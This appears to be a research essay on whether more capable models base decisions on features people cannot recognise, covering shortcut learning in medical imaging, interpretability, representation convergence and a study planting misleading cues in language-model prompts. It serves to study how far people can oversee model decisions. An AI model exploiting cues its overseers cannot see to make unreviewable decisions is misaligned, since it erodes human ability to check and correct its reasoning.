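# Do more capable AI models base their decisions on features people cannot recognise?

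## What does it mean for a model's reasons to be legible to people?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or an answer. It learns to do this through training rather than from rules written by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The model comes to respond to patterns in the input that improve the fit, which researchers call features. Some are features that people also use for the same task. Others are easy to see but irrelevant to the task, and some are patterns that people cannot see or have no words for. Anyone who checks a decision by asking what it was based on needs the answer to be legible, meaning that it refers to something a person can recognise. Models have become far more capable in recent years, and researchers disagree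 about whether this has made their features harder to recognise.

A model that classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia may be responding to the cloudy patches in the lung that a radiologist would look for, or to signs of which hospital the scan came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the scans showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a scan's origin was strong evidence about the diagnosis. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached 0.931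 on new scans from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

A scan contains cues to the hospital it came from. One is a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital and found that it did not need the token. They divided the network's view of each scan into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify an NIH scan with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspected differences in scanning protocol, image processing or file compression, but could not say which. A diagnosis of "pneumonia" may therefore rest on lung tissue, on a metal token, or on a trace of the equipment spread across the whole picture, and someone reading the diagnosis cannot tell which.

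### Present in the model, or used by it

A feature is a pattern in the input, or a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to such a pattern. A decision feature is one that changes the model's output when it changes. Many features inside a model are not decision features, because of how a network is built. The network passes each input through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation of the input. In DenseNet-121, a design common in X-ray research, the last representation before the output has 1,024 numbers. The final layer multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. The 1,024 numbers can hold information in a combination that the weights cancel out, in which case that information does not affect the output.

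Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's representations contain. They freeze the model, collect its representations of many inputs, and train a simple classifier to predict some property from them. A successful probe is necessary to show that the model uses the property, but far from sufficient. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, probed a disease-detection network for the patient's race and got AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. They got almost the same AUCs, 0.77 to 0.79, from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 from an untrained network with random weights. The probe's success on the disease-detection network therefore doesn't show that the network used race in its diagnoses.

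The same thing happens with text. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify tense from the simplest model's representations with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

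Showing that a model uses a property requires intervening on the model. Elazar and colleagues (2021) delete a property from the representation and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They found that how well a probe reads a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) restates their argument. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding includes both use and intervention in her definition of representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). On her account, activity inside a model represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and swapping in the activity from another input can make the model err in a predictable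 way.

Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The networks evidently used the hospital cue when it helped predict pneumonia, though the experiment does not show which part of the image revealed the hospital.

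A more direct method is to change the input itself. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built an image generator with one control for each of seven signs on a dermatologists' checklist, then moved one control at a time and measured the change in the classifiers' scores. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, with an average increase equivalent to multiplying the odds of melanoma by about 23, and in all six trained on another. The response was about four times that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels. However, the pigmentation control also changed other signs, and it changed one of them, a blue-white veil over the lesion, more than it changed pigmentation. The classifiers therefore use something that this control changes, most likely pigmentation,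 which is the only sign named in the control's label.

Information that a model encodes without any apparent use may still be harmful. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-rays, eye photographs and skin images all encode age, race and sex, and links that encoding to gaps in performance between groups of patients. Researchers have to test each model to find out whether it uses the information it encodes.

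### Four questions about a feature

When an intervention has shown that a feature drives a decision, discussions of whether people "understand" the feature often conflate four questions: can people perceive it, can they describe it correctly enough for someone else to find it, do they use it themselves for this task, and would they endorse its use? A decision feature is legible when a person can perceive it, describe it correctly and recognise it in new cases. People often don't use a legible feature themselves, or wouldn't endorse its use.

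| Feature and task | Perceive? | Name? | Use? | Endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation of a skin lesion, for melanoma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grass in the background, for recognising a cow | Yes | Yes | Seldom, if the cow is in plain view | No |
| A chest drain, for finding a collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | Not for an untreated patient | No |
| Traces of sex in a photograph of the retina | Only after training | Partly | No | Depends on the purpose |
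| A pixel pattern too faint to see, for any label it predicts | No | No | No | Disputed |

Grass and chest drains are legible to people but are still bad reasons for a model's decision. Drains are used to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that looks for them will do well on archived scans but miss new patients who don't have one yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains alongside pen marks on skin and the position of the patient in COVID-19 scans. Rahman and colleagues cite a certified skin-cancer network in which surgical ink marks raised the melanoma scores and cut specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. A model can also use good and bad reasons in the same decision. In an audit by DeGrave and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, five dermatology classifiers used pigmentation, as dermatologists do,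 but also background skin texture and colour balance.

A model's reason can also be reliable even if people would not accept it. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of patients X-rayed with portable machines on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use where an X-ray was taken to help predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues point out that this kind of cue reflects ordinary medical practice and may hold up well at other hospitals. A doctor would still want the model to base its diagnosis on the lungs rather than on the location.

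Human perception fails most clearly with demographic traits. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of chest imaging experience, to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. A probe on a chest X-ray model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. No one has convincingly identified the cue. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55 and breast density alone with 0.54, while the image models did far better.

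The radiologists in that comparison had no practice at the task, and practice can matter a great deal. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports a model that predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.93. Clinicians had no known way of doing this. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues then used a network to identify retinal features that differ between the sexes and taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lessons, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their scores rose by more than two and a half standard deviations. Legibility therefore depends on the observer as well as the feature, and people often cannot see a feature because nobody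 has yet taught them to look for it.

A model may also use a concept before people have a name for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that researchers are biased towards finding human concepts in networks, and that people will need to coin words for concepts they don't already have. If that is right, a feature that has no name today may still get one. The effort needed to learn the feature also matters, since one that takes an expert weeks to learn is of little use to someone who must review a decision this afternoon.

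### Finding candidates

People can test a feature only once they suspect the model uses it, and two tools suggest most of the candidates. An importance map shades an image according to how much each part contributed to the output. Zech and colleagues made theirs from a seven-by-seven grid of activity in the network's last layers, scoring how strongly each cell indicated one hospital over the others. Cells this deep in a network draw on a wide area of the image, so 36 cells that indicate a hospital are not 36 independent clues. Grad-CAM, which *A panoramic perspective* describes as a mainstream tool for eye images, weights the activity by how much the output would shift if that activity changed slightly.

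Such a map shows a location, but the viewer has to guess which feature there the model used. *Mask of Truth* makes this point about eye photographs, where a model may use the correct region but the wrong feature within it. Rahman and colleagues note that some kinds of map do not change even when researchers scramble the model's weights. Researchers can also produce a map for a decision that has no sensible basis. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and its maps were spurious.

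A sparse autoencoder is a second network that works on the model's representation instead of the image. It learns a large dictionary of directions in the model's internal activity and rebuilds each representation from a handful of them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given direction most strongly and try to say what they have in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the method assumes features combine by simple addition and that few are active at once. A direction that is hard to name may therefore represent a concept people don't have, or may capture a familiar one badly. It may also have no effect on the model's decisions, which researchers can check only by switching it off or turning it up.

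### Capability and what travels with it

Capability is how well a model performs its tasks. It is easy to confuse with scale (the size of the model, its training data or its training computation), training method and release date. A newer, more capable model is usually also larger, has been trained on more and different data, and has gone through training steps that did not exist a few years earlier. If people find its features harder to recognise, any of those differences could be the cause.

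*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares a chest X-ray foundation model, trained on broad data for general use, with a network trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset. It finds that the foundation model's representations separate patients by sex and race more sharply. Because the two models were trained differently, the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, and it doesn't show whether either model uses this information. Ravichander and colleagues isolated one such influence by changing one thing at a time. When they replaced word representations learned from a large body of text with random starting values, the accuracy of the tense probe on their simplest model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on the main task fell only from 62.2% to 57.0%. Most of what the probe had found came from the earlier training data and had little to do with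 how well the model performed its main task.

Capability is also hard to measure independently. The lopsided pneumonia networks scored higher at their own hospitals because they relied on the hospital cue. Anyone who treated those scores as a measure of capability would conclude that better models use worse reasons, but the Indiana scans show that the networks had become worse at finding pneumonia.

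To show that capability itself reduces legibility, a study would have to compare many models across a range of ability, measured on data where shortcuts fail. It would need to hold model size, training data and training method fixed or vary them separately, and to repeat training runs, since two copies of one model can differ by chance. It would also have to confirm by intervention that the models use the features in question to make their decisions. It would then test whether people given the same time and instruction can describe those features and recognise them in new cases. The models would need to face the same decisions, because people give stronger models harder problems, which may have no simple reason for anyone to recognise. A steady fall in recognition as ability rose under these conditions would support the claim, while level or improving recognition would count against it.

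Looser comparisons are still useful to an overseer who must approve the next model and wants to know whether its reasons will be harder to follow, whatever the cause. But a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the cause is capability, which nobody will want to give up, or a training method that could be changed.

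## Why might legibility fall, or rise, as models improve?

Whether better models should be easier or harder to follow depends largely on where human concepts come from. If human concepts mostly reflect how the world is structured, a better model should find the same ones. If they depend more on human eyes, memory and needs, a model could become very accurate without using them. In the best-known proposal in AI safety, which draws on both ideas, legibility dips, recovers and then declines as models improve.

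### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, sketched a curve of how easily people can understand a model's internals as the model gets stronger. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The curve starts high because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple linear formula. It drops for middling models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes that only partly match them. It climbs as models approach human performance and can express the real concepts. Beyond human performance, it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

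The evidence for this rise in legibility was Olah's experience with image classifiers. He found InceptionV1, from 2014, easier to understand than AlexNet, a weaker network from 2012. In a comment reviewing Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan doubted that this was enough, because researchers did not know how the networks built their apparently human concepts, and because an unconstrained search for the image that most activates a neuron tends to produce something bizarre. He added that a system can use simple concepts that are still hard to extract. People easily understand their own concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists cannot identify them from the brain's wiring.

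The predicted fall in legibility at the end of the curve had even less support. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, belonged on the curve, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation". He supposed that it had concepts human players lack, but noted that ordinary image models also have concepts unfamiliar to people, and that he had learned a lot about distinguishing dog breeds from studying them. He hoped that people could still grasp such concepts with effort, though he expected the effort to keep growing. On this account, superhuman features may never become impossible to learn. Hubinger thought the final drop might disappear if AI systems assisted the human overseer.

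The dip later became known as the "valley of confused abstractions", where an abstraction is a feature that summarises many details at once. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* records a challenge from Neel Nanda, who also studies the insides of models. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but Nanda pointed out that one-layer transformers (the smallest version of the design behind modern language models) are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah replied that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

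He still saw a pattern in image models. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no intermediate layer and very hard to understand if it has one. Larger digit networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier than those, and InceptionV1 is easier again. But he called these observations unsystematic and listed several possible causes besides confused concepts. The weaker models may have overfitted, memorising quirks of a small dataset. They may have had more superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. He thought superposition was the main influence in language models.

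If the valley in legibility comes from weak models lacking the right concepts, greater capability will raise legibility again. If it comes from overfitting or superposition, more varied data or a wider network might raise legibility without making the model more capable.

Another commenter suggested that the curve might still be right if its vertical axis showed the amount of capability people can explain instead of the fraction. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. A large model might contain more that people understand, but also much more that they don't. For someone approving a single decision, the fraction is more useful, since the decision may rest on the part nobody has explained.

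### The case for convergence

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect legibility to rise as models improve. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the fact that distant parts of the world depend on very little of what happens in any one place. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation, so that angle summarises the gear. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have a summary like this, far smaller than the system itself, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

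If all three hold, a capable model's features should mostly match concepts people already have. A comment on Wentworth's post distinguishes the claim that the world contains useful abstractions from the stronger claim that it contains a unique set of them. Only the stronger claim implies that people and machines share concepts. The commenter thought competing schools within a science were evidence against uniqueness.

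Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements of two separate portions of a gas. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, and the two variables may be quite different. Alice's variable Λ has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
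- **Redundancy:** either observation alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. You can determine the temperature from either portion of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you almost no information about the other.

The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if Λ satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Both observations reveal Λ, so Λ is information they share, and Bob's variable must contain all the information they share or the observations would not be independent given it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Λ must be computable from either. The result is robust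 to small errors. In a worked example with two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin, the coin's bias determines the median of a batch to within about 0.12 bits.

If Alice is a person and Bob is a model, the theorem guarantees that the person's natural concepts can be computed from the model's variables. It guarantees the reverse only if the model's variables are natural too. "Computable" is also weaker than "recognisable", and Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables. The bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A model that beats people at a task is making better predictions about something, and the theorem does not apply to those observations.

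In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose, based on measurements, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they feed both the same items and list each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well across a range of visual tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models.

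Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They also analyse an idealised world in which every kind of observation, such as an image or a sentence, captures each event completely. In that world, a model trained to tell which observations occur close together learns a similarity between a and b that equals log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], up to a constant. This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance, and it is the same for images and text. Real colours fit this pattern somewhat, since co-occurrence in text and in pixels both yield a layout of colours close to the one people perceive.

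The highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak. They also give two reasons for caution about legibility. Developers often try to imitate people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds would work. Special-purpose systems also may not converge, because shortcuts can work well on a narrow task. This could apply to many medical classifiers and game programs.

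### What the critics of convergence found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations being compared have nothing in common. Wider representations produce more similarity by chance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score found by chance. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, repeating the whole search, and counting only similarity above the shuffled level.

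Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with a standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by neighbour overlap. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

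Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an item's ten nearest neighbours could be only loosely related to it. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools, so pool size alone doesn't explain the drop.

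Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the trend had partly continued on two older measures of language ability. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, however, recent models had stopped becoming more like the vision model, and the old trend line predicted their scores less accurately than simply using the average would have.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence that models' representations converge overwhelming, though it acknowledges that convergence is linked to performance only when measured by neighbour overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests agreement on relations and agreement on distances separately, both among neighbours and across the whole dataset. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that agreement between models may partly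 reflect correlations they have all picked up by accident, and recommends tests tied to tasks. Koepke and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

Vision models agreed closely with one another about the fine differences between images of the same kind of object, and language models agreed with one another about captions of those images. But the two groups arranged the fine detail differently, and lengthening the captions beyond roughly 100 to 250 words did not bring them closer. This mismatch may be the most telling result for legibility, because it could mean that vision models share consistent features that a written description does not convey. However, the study compared vision models with language models reading captions, and people looking at the images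 might recognise more.

### More than one way past human skill

On Olah's curve, models pass through human-like concepts as they improve from weak to superhuman. The main objection is that concepts don't fall on a single line from worse to better. They can differ in many ways, and a set of unfamiliar concepts might predict the world as well as the human set. A model could then go from below human skill to above it without its concepts ever resembling human ones.

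Defenders of convergence reply that the world limits which concepts a model is likely to learn. "Tree" picks out a cluster of similar things that any attentive observer on Earth would notice. "Betrayal" depends much more on how human minds work, though a model that has to deal with people would probably need that concept too. On this view, current models' strange concepts result from narrow training, and training on broader tasks would remove them.

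The tree example is limited because people notice only the clusters they are able to notice. If the world contained equally tight and useful patterns that human minds could not grasp, nobody would have a word for them. People also lacked some very useful concepts, such as entropy, for most of history. Several essays reject Wentworth's hypothesis, including *Abstractions are not Natural*, which makes many of the same points as another that calls natural abstractions observer-dependent.

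Comparing a network with young children could test whether its odd concepts are simply immature. If they are, the children should make similar mistakes. If the network and the children are equally accurate but make different mistakes, more than one set of concepts can support that level of skill. A partial mismatch with human concepts could still prevent effective oversight. If a third of a model's concepts were cruder than human ones, a third were human and a third were beyond human understanding, many of its decisions would involve an unfamiliar concept.

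### When faint cues outvote a visible one

Legibility can also fall without any alien concepts, because a better model may use more pieces of weak evidence. Suppose a model must choose between two equally common labels. One visible cue points to the right label 85% of the time. Three faint cues, which people cannot perceive, are each right 70% of the time. Whichever label is right, the four cues err independently.

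The most accurate way to combine such cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often it is right. The visible cue gets ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.735, and each faint cue gets ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847. Two faint cues together weigh 1.695, just less than the visible cue, but three weigh 2.542. The model therefore goes against the visible cue only when all three faint cues point the other way.

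| Visible cue | Faint cues | Probability | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one right | 0.85 × 0.973 = 0.8271 | Right |
| Right | All wrong | 0.85 × 0.027 = 0.0230 | Wrong, visible cue overruled |
| Wrong | All right | 0.15 × 0.343 = 0.0515 | Right, visible cue overruled |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 0.15 × 0.657 = 0.0986 | Wrong |

The two "right" rows add up to an accuracy of about 87.9%, up from 85% for the visible cue alone. The faint cues outweigh the visible one in 7.4% of cases (2.3% + 5.1%), and the decision is right in about 69% of those (0.0515 / 0.0744). An overseer who reversed every decision that contradicted the visible cue would bring accuracy back down to 85%. If the overseer let those decisions stand, none would have a visible reason and almost a third would be wrong.

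The faint cues also matter in cases that look normal. All three agree with one another 37% of the time (0.343 + 0.027), and when they do, they determine the answer regardless of the visible cue. Usually the visible cue agrees with them too, so nobody would notice that changing the visible cue would not have changed the answer.

This depends largely on the three faint cues erring independently. If they always erred together, they would amount to a single 70% cue and should never outweigh the visible cue. A model that mistook them for independent evidence would follow them every time, and its accuracy would drop to 70%. Even if the cues are independent, three of them can outweigh an 85% visible cue only if each is right more than about 64% of the time, and three 70% cues cannot outweigh a visible cue that is right more than about 92.7% of the time.

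With nine independent faint cues instead of three, accuracy would reach about 93.8%, and the model would overrule the visible cue in about 13% of cases. But a model that learned to read the visible cue well enough to be right 93% of the time from that alone would beat the original four-cue model, and would never need to overrule what people can see. The arithmetic shows that faint cues can improve accuracy, but experiments are needed to find out whether better models improve by collecting more of them or by reading visible evidence better.

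### Predictions for vision, games and language

The theories' predictions differ by field, partly because the gap between model and human skill varies and partly because only some models learn from human work.

| Theory | Vision | Games | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's curve | Legibility rises up to human accuracy, then falls | Falls, since the best programs far outplay people | Unclear, since the smallest models are already easy to read |
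| Convergence | Rises, at least for broad categories | Rises if the game itself favours human concepts, though narrow systems may be exceptions | Rises, helped by training on human writing |
| Many possible concepts | No steady trend; models can match people's accuracy and make different errors | Lowest in programs that learn without human games | Higher for concepts common in human writing than for others |
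| Accumulating faint cues | Falls as models pick up more weak patterns | Falls as programs add up more small advantages | Falls in close cases, where the obvious reason may not be the deciding one |

Olah's curve and the convergence theories both predict that legibility rises as models approach human performance, so a rise there supports both. Their predictions differ only where models outperform people, which makes chess and Go a better test than most image recognition. The many-concepts objection differs from both before that point, because it holds that a model could reach human accuracy with concepts people do not share. Evidence of this could come from the errors image models make or from how closely their similarity judgments match people's.

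Language models are the hardest case to place on Olah's curve. A model can be better than people at one task and worse at another, so it has no single position. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, which should pull them towards human concepts under any of these theories. Their use of human concepts is therefore weak evidence that the structure of the world leads models to those concepts. A chess program that arrived at a notion such as king safety without ever seeing a human game would be stronger evidence.

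## Do stronger models lean more on shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change, as the hospital traces in the pneumonia X-rays did. Early comparisons of small and large models gave conflicting results on whether shortcuts are a bigger problem in larger models. Newer comparisons show no steady trend. Most of these studies compare models by size rather than capability, and nearly all concern shortcuts that people can name.

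### Why the easiest cue wins

Training rewards a network for the right output, regardless of how the network reached it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. It learned location. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule, and a test on new pictures with the same layout would not have exposed the problem.

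Part of the reason is how training measures error. The usual measure for classification is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. With two equally common labels, a network that has learned nothing scores 0.69. If grass alone lets it give "cow" a probability of 99%, the error falls to 0.01, and learning about horns and legs can hardly reduce it further. Geirhos and colleagues note that this measure encourages networks to stop learning after finding a simple predictor, and that the standard training algorithm also favours simple functions.

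Which features count as simple depends on the network's design. The network in the star experiment had separate weights for every pixel, which made location easy to learn. A convolutional network applies the same detectors across the whole picture, so it could not have used location as a shortcut. More data often doesn't help, because cows stand on grass most of the time and a million extra photographs will mostly repeat that pattern.

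### Use the cue, memorise the exceptions

Large networks can memorise individual training examples, which small ones can't. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this can make models rely more on shortcuts. They used photographs of faces, in which hair colour correlated with gender, and photographs of birds, in which waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. They divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and cue (such as waterbirds over land), and measured each model's error on the group it handled worst. During training, they reweighted the examples so that all four groups counted equally, regardless of size.

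On the faces, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On the birds, worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the large ones.

To see how this can happen, suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The background matches the bird in 950 of them, and the 50 exceptions are split evenly between the two kinds. The background is always easy to read, but the bird is sometimes small or half hidden, so a rule based on its shape gets 10% of the photographs wrong for every combination of bird and background. A small model can't avoid the errors its rule makes, but a large one can memorise the photographs the rule gets wrong.

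| Training | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Background: 50 errors, against 100 for shape | Background: 50 photographs to memorise, against 100 for shape |
| Reweighted so that groups count equally | Shape: 10% weighted error, against 50% for background | Background: 50 to memorise, against 100 for shape |
| Cut to 25 photographs per group | Shape: 10 errors, against 50 for background | Shape: 10 to memorise, against 50 for background |

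Reweighting pushes the small model towards shape, because the background rule fails on two whole groups, which now carry half the weight. It doesn't do this to the large model, which can reach zero error on every training example with either rule and so learns the one that leaves fewer examples to memorise. On new photographs with the same mix, the background rule is right 95% of the time and the shape rule 90%, so the large model scores higher overall, even though it gets every new waterbird on land wrong.

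Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model whose inputs include many random noise features. Among all the weights w that fit every training example, training settles on those with the smallest sum of squares, ‖w‖², and each memorised example adds to that sum. With n examples, of which n_min are exceptions, and noise of size σ²:

- **Using the shortcut:** some solution has ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_min/σ².
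- **Using the genuine feature:** every solution has ‖w‖² ≥ c · n/σ².

Here a, b and c are constants. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut gives the smaller sum. The proof also requires the shortcut to be much less noisy than the genuine feature. In simulations, making the model larger no longer hurt performance when the researchers balanced the groups or removed the shortcut.

A network memorises an exception by responding to noise found only in that photograph, which no person would recognise as a reason for anything. But this noise has almost no effect on how the network classifies other photographs. It classifies new ones by their background, which people can easily recognise even though it is a bad reason.

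The large models could also learn the genuine feature when the data favoured it. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the face dataset by keeping only 3.4% of it, and the large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%, below the best small network's 25.6%.

### Cues planted in a prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts that a language model picks up without any training. They gave models a prompt with four labelled reviews and a new review to classify. They added a neutral word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every example with one of the labels. They then added the same cue to new reviews with the opposite label and measured how far accuracy dropped. The table gives their results for four sizes of OPT, a family of open language models.

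| Model (parameters) | Accuracy on film reviews, no cue | Drop with cue word | Drop with cue sentence | Drop on product reviews, cue sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 90.1% | 5.8 points | 21.8 points | 49.8 points |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their film review results mostly support this, and the largest model was also less accurate than the smallest when the cue was present. On product reviews with the cue sentence, however, the largest model's accuracy fell the least. They also compared two sizes of GPT-2. The cue word lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 points in the smaller model and 33.7 in the larger, but the smaller one had started at chance, so it had almost no accuracy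 to lose.

It is also debatable whether this counts as worse reasoning. A model given labelled examples is meant to work out what goes with each label, and in these prompts the cue did go with one of them. A model that is better at finding patterns in examples will find this one too. In one test with eight examples, planting the cue in one example caused a larger drop than planting it in four. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can be more sensitive to accidental patterns in a prompt, which is separate from what they learned in training.

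### When larger models do better

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with ordinary training, since developers often don't know which groups their data contains. They varied the depth and width of several image and language networks. Larger networks never did meaningfully worse on the worst group. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on two datasets. On one of these, the bird photographs, a ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18. Size made little difference on the faces, or for networks trained from scratch.

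The made-up dataset accounts for much of the disagreement with Sagawa and colleagues. Under ordinary training, small and large models both rely on the background, so a larger model can't do much worse. Sagawa and colleagues also found poor worst-group results at every size without reweighting. Pretraining changes the comparison by making the genuine feature easier to detect. If a pretrained network misjudges the bird's shape in only 3% of photographs, the shape rule leaves 30 photographs to memorise, while the background rule leaves 50, so even a large model should rely on shape.

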